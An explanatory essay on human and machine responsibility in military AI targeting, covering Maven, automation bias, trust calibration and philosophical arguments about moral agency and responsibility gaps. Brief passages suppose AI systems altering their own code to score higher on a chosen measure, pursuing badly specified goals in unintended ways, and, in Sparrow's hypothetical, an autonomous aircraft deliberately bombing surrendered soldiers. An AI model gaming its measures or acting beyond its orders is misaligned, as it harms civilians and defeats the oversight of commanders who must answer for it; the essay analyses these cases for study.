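# Judging Human and Machine Responsibility in Military AI by What the Systems Can and Cannot Do

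## How AI enters military decisions, and what it means to judge it correctly

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers people assessments, targets or courses of action, which they may accept or reject. Military staffs use it for supply, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming, and also to help choose what to attack, where the stakes are far higher. The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which US forces have used in the war with Iran. A guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025.

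In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that people, not software, must comply with that law. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge for themselves whether it is lawful, and they answer for that judgement. Someone who works with a decision-support system can therefore misjudge how reliable it is, or mistake it for something that could have duties or deserve blame.

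### From a sensor to a strike

Suppose a drone films a warehouse where trucks come and go at night. In this example, the steps from the footage to a strike follow *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, and the software does what public accounts of Maven describe.

Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, mark possible targets in the live video with a yellow box. An intelligence analyst reviews the box and accepts or rejects the label. This review is the first point at which a person can stop a nomination, but it covers only what the model has marked. If the model misses a rocket launcher, analysts can still look for it themselves, but they have far too much footage to watch it all. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review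 a single day of the company's imagery.

If the analyst accepts the label, staff open an electronic folder on the warehouse and fill it with intelligence, legal and planning information. The commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, that is, to check that it is what the staff think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or a possible civilian use, because the agencies could not cope with every case. The commander may proceed even if the agencies express doubt. A mislabelled warehouse that arouses no suspicion could therefore go unvetted.

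The next step is validation, in which a board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may open fire). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The intelligence directorate may build a database of thousands of possible targets, according to an outline by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* reproduced in Defense One (2026). If the warehouse is really a food-aid depot, the board should catch the mistake at this step, provided someone has given it that information.

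Specialists then work out how to hit the target. A planner called a weaponeer matches it with a weapon, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Maven can rank the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike. A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful, including whether it would be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The lawyer can object, but the commander decides and may approve, refuse or change the proposed list of targets. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding to strike based on numbers alone, such as a casualty estimate.

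The unit that carries out the order must make a last check by identifying the target before engaging it. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a lawful target, the unit must cancel or suspend the attack.

Someone can therefore question the nomination at six points and halt it at most of them. The protection this gives depends on whether anyone along the way looks at new information. If the board, the lawyer, the commander and the crew all work from the first analyst's label, they are repeating one check. The ICRC similarly warns that when several decision-support systems feed one process, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

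Time pressure weakens the checks further. If the target is the trucks, and they are about to leave, forces use what the manual calls dynamic targeting, in which they must answer the same questions in much less time. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes such a case. The analyst asks the software for new options that use only the assets already on station. It returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm, and the officer, the lawyer and the commander must weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. The same people are still involved, but the same software produced both the option and the estimate they are considering.

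Officials often describe such a procedure as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Outsiders can't tell from this assurance what the person deciding knew or had time to examine. The ICRC uses the phrase "human rubber stamp" for someone who launches an attack based only on the software's output.

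### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, by matching sensor readings to a stored target profile. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such a weapon need not contain any AI; some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

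Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while decision-support software can shape several phases. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may fire at once, but the same mistake by decision-support software kills no one unless a person acts on it. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that it leaves human judgement intact.

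The difference between a decision-support system and a supervised autonomous weapon can be small. Janes, a defence publisher, reported after conversations with Palantir in May 2026 that elements of the software behind Maven can run automatically until an operator approves a target, after which the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. If approval is reduced to a tap on a screen, the main difference may be that when the person does nothing, the decision-support system waits and the autonomous weapon fires.

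### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a belief about how well a system will perform. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. An analyst who doubts the software but has forty nominations to clear before noon may rely on it without trusting it. Her colleague may trust it completely and still check each label by hand because his orders require it. Overtrust is believing a system is more reliable or capable than it is. Better information may correct overtrust, but it does little for an analyst who relies on the software because she is short of time.

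Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two errors that result from it. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the software labels a food depot an arms store and the analyst passes the label on. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alarm, as when no box appears around a launcher and so nobody looks there.

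Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite knowing that it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, an officer might overrule a recognition model because it once embarrassed him, even though he knows its record is better than his own. Doubting a system whose record nobody has measured is ordinary caution rather than aversion.

Each piece of advice can end in one of four ways:

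| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Good advice lost; algorithm aversion, if the person knew the system to be the more reliable judge |
| **The advice is wrong** | Error passed on; automation bias, if the advice took the place of checking | Error caught |

If the software marks nothing in a scene and the analyst moves on, she counts as having followed advice that nothing was there. If there was a launcher in the scene, her error of omission belongs in the lower left cell, along with errors of commission.

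Trust, reliance or expectations are calibrated when they match the system's measured reliability in the conditions of use, which can only be judged over many cases. General scepticism can lead to worse decisions than accepting everything a model produces, while knowing where the model fails can lead to better ones. Suppose a model gets 90 labels in 100 right. An analyst who accepts them all makes 90 correct decisions and passes on 10 errors. A second analyst has heard that the model makes mistakes and rejects 20 labels at random. On average, she catches 2 errors but rejects 18 correct labels, so she makes 74 correct decisions. A third knows that the model fails mostly in poor light and checks the labels from dusk and dawn. He catches 8 errors and wrongly rejects 4 correct labels, so he makes 94 correct decisions.

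The count gives every error equal weight, which a commander cannot do. Accepting a false label may lead to a strike that kills the people in a food depot, while rejecting a true one may let a truck escape or cost lives on the commander's own side. An army might sensibly give up many targets to prevent one strike on a depot, but how many is a question of values that cannot be settled by measuring reliability.

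Performance also depends on the conditions of use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers who worked with Maven noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and went back to the developers to improve it. CSET explains that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. An enemy who changes tactics or practises deception creates such settings on purpose. A confidence score on the screen does not replace measuring performance in these conditions, because the score is itself one of the software's outputs and needs checking against results like any other.

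### Duties, blame and the two errors

"Right" in the table means right about a fact, such as whether a building holds rockets. Even if a model is right about the rockets, the strike can still be unlawful because of the families on the floor above. Somebody also has to judge whether the strike is lawful, and the question of responsibility arises with that judgement.

Before an act, responsibility consists of duties. The analyst must check the label, the lawyer must give sound advice, and the commander must take feasible precautions. After the act, it consists of answering for what happened, which can include blame and punishment. Blame normally presupposes a duty that the person could have met, so the outcome alone does not determine whether someone is to blame. An analyst may pass on a wrong label after doing everything her duty required, or approve a correct one without looking at it.

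Responsibility can also be moral, legal or institutional. Moral responsibility depends on what people deserve, given what they knew and could control. Legal responsibility depends on whether they, or their state, broke the law. Institutional responsibility comes with the duties of a post or an organisation. Suppose the food depot burns because a procurement office bought the software without testing it on winter imagery, and nobody told the analyst it was untested. She may deserve no moral blame, and a court may find no crime, but the office must still answer for failing to test the software, which was its job.

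Each of these forms of responsibility needs someone to bear it. A moral agent is an individual or organisation that can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on them, and so can bear duties and blame. The international relations theorist Toni Erskine uses the term "misplaced responsibility" for assigning duties or blame to something that cannot bear or discharge them.

People can badly misjudge a system's reliability without being confused about its moral status. In the UK, 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local Post Office branches, faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement because the Post Office relied on figures from a faulty accounting system. Kahn and colleagues treat the affair as a notable case of automation bias, although the software was not AI, because its users accepted false figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. The accusers looked for human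 culprits and blamed innocent people, a mistake that did not require anyone to think of the software as a moral agent.

A commander can also judge a system's reliability correctly and still be wrong about who is responsible for its errors. In a hypothetical case, one commander knows from tests that a recognition model mislabels one building in ten, so he has his staff check every label against a second source. His trust matches the evidence, but one false label still gets through and a strike destroys a clinic. He tells the inquiry that the algorithm chose the target and is at fault. By blaming something that cannot answer to the inquiry, he excludes himself, his staff and whoever approved the checking procedure from scrutiny.

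Testing, training and better software can reduce misjudgements of reliability, but they do not correct the commander's mistake. Even a model that mislabelled only one building in a million would have no duty towards the people in the clinic, and those who relied on it would still have to explain why they had struck that building.

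## Why current AI systems are not moral agents, and how responsibility is shifted onto them

A commander who tells an inquiry that an algorithm was at fault is treating the algorithm as a moral agent, something that can be held responsible for what it does. Toni Erskine's *AI and the future of IR* (2024), where IR stands for international relations, explains why no current machine is a moral agent. Erskine starts with states and organisations because people already blame some things that aren't human, as when they condemn a state for a war of aggression. If such judgements make sense, a machine can't be ruled out as a moral agent merely because it isn't human, so current machines must fail to qualify for some other reason.

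### What it takes to have duties

On Erskine's account, a moral agent must deliberate, act on its reasons, and understand what it is doing and what will probably follow. A moral agent need not be good. A court can condemn a war criminal because he is a moral agent, while a toddler is owed protection by everyone without being one. A moral agent can be blamed, but whether it deserves blame also depends on whether it had the competence and freedom to act otherwise. A soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian may have an excuse, but she is still a moral agent.

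The threshold for moral agency is modest. People meet it even though, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill has stressed, they reason badly, know little and depend on one another.

Organisations can meet this standard too. A defence ministry gathers reports, weighs options in committees, and may adopt a policy that none of its officials would have chosen alone. After a disaster it can hold an inquiry and rewrite its manual. Erskine would count this as deliberation, action and reflection by the ministry itself, provided that it keeps its identity as members come and go and sees itself as a unit. Most states and corporations qualify. The G7 and "the international community" don't, because they lack a formal structure for making decisions, so responsibility stays with the governments and other bodies that can decide. Even when a ministry is to blame, its officials remain responsible for their own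 part.

The philosopher Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, also holds that some organised groups bear responsibility beyond that of their members. According to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Hakli and Mäkelä deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible. If they are right, survivors of an attack on a clinic can blame officials, but not the ministry or the machine.

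### Reflexive autonomy

Erskine's argument about machines has four steps:

1. Only something that can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on them can have duties or deserve blame.
2. A machine could do this only if it had reflexive autonomy, meaning that it could evaluate and revise the rules its makers gave it and act on reasons of its own.
3. No present machine has reflexive autonomy.
4. So no present machine has duties or deserves blame. Both remain with the people and institutions that use it.

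Armed forces use "autonomous" in a much weaker sense. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can use radar to search for, track and attack a target without human intervention. But it reacts to radar returns by following rules its designers wrote to serve their own purposes and the navy's. It cannot reconsider those purposes, so it could not have chosen otherwise.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is not entirely clear. Requiring a moral agent to be able to rewrite its own code seems too strict by human standards, since people cannot rewrite their own brains, and upbringing shaped many of their preferences before they could object. The requirement also seems too lax, since a program might alter its code to score higher on a measure its developers picked, and the aim would still be the developers'. The requirement must therefore be that the machine's reasons are its own.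 Erskine relies here on a definition of autonomy as acting on factors that are "authentic in some sense", which nobody could test. The vagueness does not matter for the Phalanx or an image-recognition model, because neither weighs reasons at all. It is more of a problem for systems that produce something resembling an argument.

### Accounts that define agency by function

Some philosophers require less of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require only interactivity (the system responds to its surroundings by changing state), autonomy (it can also change state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which it changes state). A target-nomination program would meet these conditions if it reacted to new footage, started its own searches overnight and adjusted its parameters when analysts corrected it. It would then be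 an agent, and a morally good or evil one depending on whether its actions stayed within a threshold that an observer can check. If the threshold is zero nominations of protected sites, a program that nominates a hospital is evil in this sense, even if it has no mind, free will or feelings.

Floridi and Sanders mostly don't contradict Erskine, because they separate morality from responsibility, and their moral agents need not be responsible for anything. Their account seems useful for an inquiry, which could record that a program had acted wrongly, and withdraw the program, before deciding who must answer for the result. But their vocabulary is a problem, because a report that calls software an evil moral agent invites readers to stop looking for the people responsible.

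On this account, agency also depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which features an observer chooses to describe. An analyst who sees only a program's outputs may find that it changes its own rules, while the engineer who wrote its updating procedure sees a fixed procedure running as written. This dependence is tolerable when classifying systems, but it makes no sense for blame to depend on the observer's point of view.

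List comes closer to opposing this view. He calls something an intentional agent if it has states that represent the world, states that set its goals, and the ability to pursue those goals based on its representations. Both firms and robots can meet these conditions. He argues that social scientists cannot explain firms' behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, which gives a provisional reason to think their agency is real. Moral agency requires more, but he thinks artificial systems might have it under certain conditions. He would let regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents or someone had agreed to take on the liability.

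Erskine could accept much of this, including List's remark that weaker systems may be best seen as "advanced tools". The two differ over the engineering. Erskine thinks a plan to build a weapon that is both fully autonomous and certain to follow the ethics of war is close to incoherent, because an agent with its own reasons could choose to do wrong. This is a good argument against anyone who promises that such a weapon will always act ethically, but it is less damaging to List, who could reply that human soldiers can also choose to do wrong and armies still employ them.

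*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. If a defence ministry agrees in writing to accept liability for a targeting program's errors, the victims know whom to sue, but the agreement doesn't make the ministry blameworthy. The ministry might be blameworthy if it approved the program without testing it.

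The responsible agent may also be the army with the software inside it. At the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop, where Erskine also spoke, David Storrs-Fox asked whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy. Erskine's theory seems to allow that it can. She describes an institution as consisting of rules and procedures as well as people, and no rule is a moral agent by itself. Software could likewise be part of how an army reaches decisions without being a second party to blame.

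### Whether the newest systems change the premise

The third step is harder to defend for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, than for a sentry gun. In the text they produce, these models appear to weigh options and reconsider earlier answers. Since late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to supply models for American defence work. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, maintain that the models only simulate deliberation, judgement and self-reflection. The models predict which symbol is likely to come next and are not designed to seek the truth, so a false statement is as normal an output as a true one.

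This argument gives good reason not to treat a model's statement that it has carefully weighed the harm to civilians as proof that it has. But it does not prove that models lack every capacity in question, because how a system produces its outputs doesn't settle what it can do. A ministry's deliberations could be described as clerks passing memos, and Erskine rejects that sort of reduction for ministries. The systems of 2025 and 2026 can also break an assignment into steps, run code, detect a failure and change the plan, with little supervision. By the functional standards she applies to organisations, that is at least part of deliberation.

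A better defence of her premise is that people set the system's aims. A system that spends hours finding a way through a computer network chooses the route, but people gave it the task, and its performance doesn't show that it could reject the task for moral reasons of its own. Departing from its instructions wouldn't show this either, because software can behave unpredictably without reflection, as when it pursues a badly specified goal in ways that nobody intended. (Unpredictability raises the separate problem of the responsibility gap, where some argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did.) So the third step still looks right, though less certainly than it did for the Phalanx.

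Whether software could be a moral agent matters little for decision support. A commander who acts on a military lawyer's advice still answers for the strike, even though the lawyer is a moral agent, and the same would be true if the adviser were software that met Erskine's threshold. Moral agency would matter more for autonomous weapons, because a machine that disobeyed for its own reasons might bear some of the blame, as a mutinous soldier does. Even then, the commander would have to explain how he had supervised it.

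### Duties handed to a tool, and human motives expected of a machine

In Erskine's theory, people can misplace responsibility in two ways. They can assign duties or blame to something that isn't a moral agent, which she thinks is already happening. They may also one day create a machine that is a moral agent and wrongly expect it to reason as they do.

When people treat a tool as an agent, they may hand it their whole duty, or imagine that their duty is lighter because the tool shares it. An analyst makes the first mistake if she skips a check because "the system has cleared it." She makes the second if she checks half-heartedly because she thinks the software is checking too. The software cannot take on any part of her duty, so in both cases she has already failed in it, even if no one has yet been killed.

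Erskine's main example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes a machine gun with computer vision that can detect and fire at people up to 3 kilometres away, and mentions reported tests in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The version Erskine discusses keeps a human in the loop, because an operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command before it fires. But an operator who approves whatever target the gun selects may come to see herself as receiving instructions, even though the decision to shoot is still hers. Erskine presents this as a risk, but has no record of Korean operators behaving this way.

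Governments could make the same mistake with software that forecasts an enemy's moves or the cost of a war. Erskine sees no reason to think committees are less prone to automation bias than individuals. A cabinet that defers to a forecast has handed its duty not to start an unjust war to the software.

The second mistake is to expect a synthetic moral agent, Erskine's term for a machine that met her threshold, to have a soldier's motives. No such machine exists, but one would feel no pain and would stand outside the social roles that shape human conduct. It wouldn't hate the enemy, which might prevent some atrocities, but it also couldn't feel for the enemy, fear disgrace, or hope that the other side would spare it in return. Each of these has helped to restrain soldiers. An army that gave the machine a soldier's duties and relied on those motives to make it keep them could be badly wrong.

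How worrying this is depends on whether a being must be able to suffer to take suffering seriously as a reason. States don't suffer, yet Erskine expects restraint from them. She can answer that states, unlike machines, have human members who can suffer. Still, she is right to conclude only that human ethical reasoning *may* prove out of reach for such an agent. Either way, even a moral agent should be given only the duties it can perform.

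### The moral buffer

Erskine draws on an older idea from engineering to explain why people would hand responsibility to a tool. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Mary Cummings (2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an automated interface can put between people and their sense of responsibility for an act. She distinguishes it from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people switch off their self-censure to do something reprehensible. The buffer lies in the interface or the procedure. It can make disengagement easier, and it can also affect an operator who has no wish to do wrong.

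Remoteness is part of the reason people shift responsibility onto these systems. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an authority told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, against 35% when the victim was elsewhere and out of contact. No computer was involved, so this is evidence about distance, and applying it to a screen in a command post is an inference. Cummings also criticises a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because she worries that it makes planning a strike feel like a game.

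The rest of the buffer comes from treating the machine as the one that acts. People are more likely to do this, she reports, when a system acts without intervention and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask of their flight automation, "What is it doing?" She also gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but because it is usually right and the staff are overworked, its estimate could become the default. A doctor could then say that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

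However, people can use a tool as an excuse even if it doesn't look like an agent. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, fears that software will turn the question of whether to go to war into a technical exercise. He quotes Erskine's warning that people can use strict criteria and calculations to "shrug off responsibility", and applies it to just war theory when its users treat it as a checklist. If officers can use a checklist to avoid responsibility, though nobody mistakes it for a moral agent, they can use a program the same way while knowing it isn't a person, so teaching them that won't stop them.

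### Sharing a task and extending a person's abilities

Erskine argues that being part of a human-machine team doesn't make a commander less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. When moral agents deliberately act together towards a goal that none could reach alone, each is responsible for the result they contribute to. If three officers must each turn a key to launch a weapon, none of them can claim only a third of the responsibility for the deaths it causes. So even an operator who wrongly regards the software as a colleague has no reason to think she is less responsible.

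This seems right, as long as it doesn't imply that everyone involved is equally to blame. The officer who ignored a warning is more to blame than the clerk who forwarded the file, because of what each knew and could control. Adding more clerks wouldn't make the officer any less to blame.

Cummings cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to feel less responsible for a task in a group, and suggests that designers keep the number of people in a decision as small as possible. That advice is hard to apply to a targeting process that relies on successive checks. She concedes that researchers understand much less about the loss of moral responsibility than about slacking at work. The sensible compromise is probably to give each checker a different question, so that no one can assume somebody else is answering it.

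Erskine's second claim is that tools which extend a person's abilities raise what others may expect of her. Sometimes this is obviously true, as when software shows the no-strike list on a planner's map. She can see at once that a building is a clinic, where she might once have needed a day to find out, so she has less excuse for missing it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that refusing to use AI can also be blameworthy where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm. The principle is fair, but Filler applies it to AI options that are more precise and "less proven". If nobody has shown that the tool would spare civilians in the conditions a commander faces, a commander who declines it hasn't knowingly accepted avoidable deaths.

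Erskine says that expectations should rise in proportion to a person's enhanced capacities "to deliberate and act". This is hard to apply when a tool is opaque or leaves no time to check, because the person can then do more but deliberate less. Suppose that an analyst works an eight-hour day and nominates ten targets, which gives her 48 minutes for each. New software lets her nominate a hundred, with under five minutes for each, but doesn't show the grounds for its suggestions. She can now do ten times as much harm and is far less able to find a mistake. Erskine also says that blame requires competence and freedom. By that condition, nobody could fairly blame the analyst for missing an error that the software concealed and she had no time to uncover. Cummings reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and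 lacked training.

An analyst who can't check a hundred targets still has a duty to say so, and to refuse to certify what she hasn't examined, so far as her position allows. Similarly, a driver whose brakes are failing can't be expected to stop in time, but she can be expected not to set off. The heavier duties belong to whoever bought the software and set the quota, because they had the time and authority to arrange things differently. Erskine allows for this by proposing supplementary responsibilities to create the conditions in which others can do their duty. Her claim is strongest if "enhanced capacities" means a better ability to understand and check, not just higher output.

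### Designing interfaces that leave responsibility with people

Erskine proposes that developers of weapons and decision-support systems make each system's decision making and limits more transparent, avoid human-like features, and add cues that remind users of their own agency and responsibility. In a targeting program, for example, a box reading "I recommend a strike" might become "Image matches launcher pattern; not tested on winter imagery; officer's decision required."

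The middle part of that message is the most useful because it gives the officer something he can act on. Reminding him that the decision is his does not help him find an error, and if he has ten seconds, it may only make him more anxious. The reminder may also protect the institution more than the civilians, by recording that someone had accepted responsibility. In *Moral Machines on the Battlefield*, Nicholas Carroll (2026) also asks for changes outside the interface, including logs of how a system reached its recommendation and commanders who treat a challenge to the machine's output as good leadership rather than insubordination.

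Erskine finds an accidental example of her third proposal in the Super aEgis II, a gun that broadcasts a warning in Korean before the operator authorises fire: "Turn back. Turn back, or we'll shoot!" She argues that the "we" draws the operator into the decision, but it could just as well do the opposite by presenting the gun as a member of the team. She suggests that the gun refer more clearly to its "human counterpart", but the gun would still speak and present the operator as its colleague, against her own advice on human-like features. An on-screen notice telling operators that they alone decide whether to fire would avoid this problem. None of these wordings comes with evidence that it changes what operators do.

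The advice against human-like features also assumes that users mistake their tools for moral agents, a psychological claim that philosophy can't establish. Erskine's most vivid evidence is a test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by treading on them. It lost leg after leg and kept crawling, until the colonel in charge stopped the test as inhumane. His pity for the robot doesn't show that he would have blamed it. Cummings cites interviews in which 29 computer science students, all men, tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from students rather than military commanders. An officer who says that the computer chose the target may believe it, may be making an excuse, or may just be describing the workflow. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary how human-like or independent a system appears, then measure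 whom people blame and whether they check its output less carefully.

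## How unpredictability and limited control affect human responsibility

Even if a commander cannot blame the software, he may not deserve all the blame himself. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they knew, or could have known, the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) applies both conditions to the people who make and use machines. He argues that an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to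 arrive, and it falls into a hole, society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

An opaque system makes it harder to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. An analyst who sees a box marked "launcher" knows how the model classified the object, but not why. She may know that nine in ten of the model's labels are correct, but she can't tell from that rate whether this one is.

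Speed weakens the control condition. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson imagines a future version of the Phalanx naval gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She formally approves every shot, one every five milliseconds, but her only real alternative is to let go of the button and leave the ship undefended.

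The two problems also make each other worse. An operator without time cannot investigate the system's recommendations, and if she can't see the reasons for them, she cannot pick out the bad ones, so she can only accept or reject them all. But ignorance excuses people only when it isn't their own fault. An officer who skipped the training can't use the excuse that nobody told him about the system's failures in winter. Erskine's claim that responsibility grows with ability doesn't change this if the tool adds only speed.

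### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks that learning machines will make blameless failures much more common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so its makers can neither predict nor fully inspect what it will do.
3. Its operators cannot supervise it if it has better information than they do or works too fast for them.
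4. So there are some actions of the machine for which nobody can justly take the blame.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The result is a gap that ordinary ways of assigning responsibility cannot close. Matthias supports the second step with a history of programming. In older expert systems, engineers could read and correct each rule. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that they cannot interpret directly, so they have to test it from outside. A system that keeps learning by trial and error in the field has to make mistakes to improve. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own program since leaving the factory.

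This step is weaker for a military model that its makers freeze before deployment. Its errors may still be hard to explain, but testers can at least measure how often it makes them.

The third step applies more directly to decision support. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since the software is meant for places that have no expert. Similarly, military image-recognition software would save analysts little work if they had to check all the footage themselves.

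Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a more drastic conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft had its reasons. He asks whom a court should try for the crime, and argues that there is no satisfactory answer:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
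2. The designers cannot justly answer for the weapon's choices if they disclosed its limits, or if its autonomy made those choices unpredictable.
3. The commanding officer cannot justly answer for choices that his orders did not determine.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. So nobody can justly answer for them, and it is unethical to use such a weapon.

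Sparrow defends the first step by arguing that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to bear the blame.

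The third step depends on a strong kind of autonomy, in which the weapon acts on its own beliefs and values. Sparrow grants that the weapons of his time were more like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land off target. His argument therefore doesn't condemn decision-support software as it stands. But he thinks a version of the problem remains even when people make the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may have to rely on an AI system that uses icons to mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot controls the trigger, but Sparrow doubts that the pilot is responsible for the result if an icon is wrong.

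### Replies to the responsibility gap

One reply is to blame people for the earlier decision to use the system. In *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, Nalin and Tripodi (2023) argue that the chain of command should answer for an unethical outcome if it deliberately used a different system when a suitable one was available. If it chose the right system and that system behaved unexpectedly, they would treat the decision as one a human had made in good faith.

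Sparrow objects that an officer would then answer for choices he did not control, but the officer answers for taking the risk, which he did control. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly when he says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't settle who is responsible for an error. A doctor who prescribes a drug that harms one patient in a thousand can't predict which patient it will harm, yet she is responsible for judging that the risk was worth taking. A commander who has seen honest test results is responsible for the same judgment when he uses a weapon.

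An analyst using decision-support software usually didn't choose it, and may never have seen the results. Simpson therefore places the main responsibility on the people and institutions that authorise a system and regulate its use. He thinks some person or body is always responsible for a death but not always to blame for it, since an army might test a system carefully, use it properly and still kill a civilian by mistake.

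For autonomous weapons, Simpson accepts this excuse only if the risk to non-combatants is lower than it would be from an army without them, and as low as the technology allows. The army also may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger. If the same standard applies to decision support, an army that never measured the risk to civilians can't claim that their deaths were nobody's fault.

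Human Rights Watch (2015) expects that programmers and commanders would mostly escape criminal liability for what fully autonomous weapons do. An institution can still compensate the victims, explain what happened and withdraw the system.

One can also deny that the responsibility gap is new or harmful. Wars have always included deaths for which nobody deserved blame, and that may be the correct verdict when everyone took all reasonable care. Some philosophers argue that AI makes too many people responsible rather than too few, since designers, buyers, commanders and operators all contribute to the harm. A different person can be responsible for each of the input/output errors, bad data and poor training involved.

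This reply seems largely right about decision support. Even an institution that was not at fault can tell the relatives who decided and why, which meets much of Sparrow's demand. But the reply is less reassuring in practice, because when many people are responsible, each can blame the others.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains in introducing Elish's work that the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

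According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish's historical cases come from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, and include the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus. In the history of autopilots, she finds that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of the flying. High-profile accidents and their press coverage can show how operators with little control come to be blamed, but not how often that blame is undeserved. Such an operator may still deserve some blame, for example if she ignored an alarm she could have acted on.

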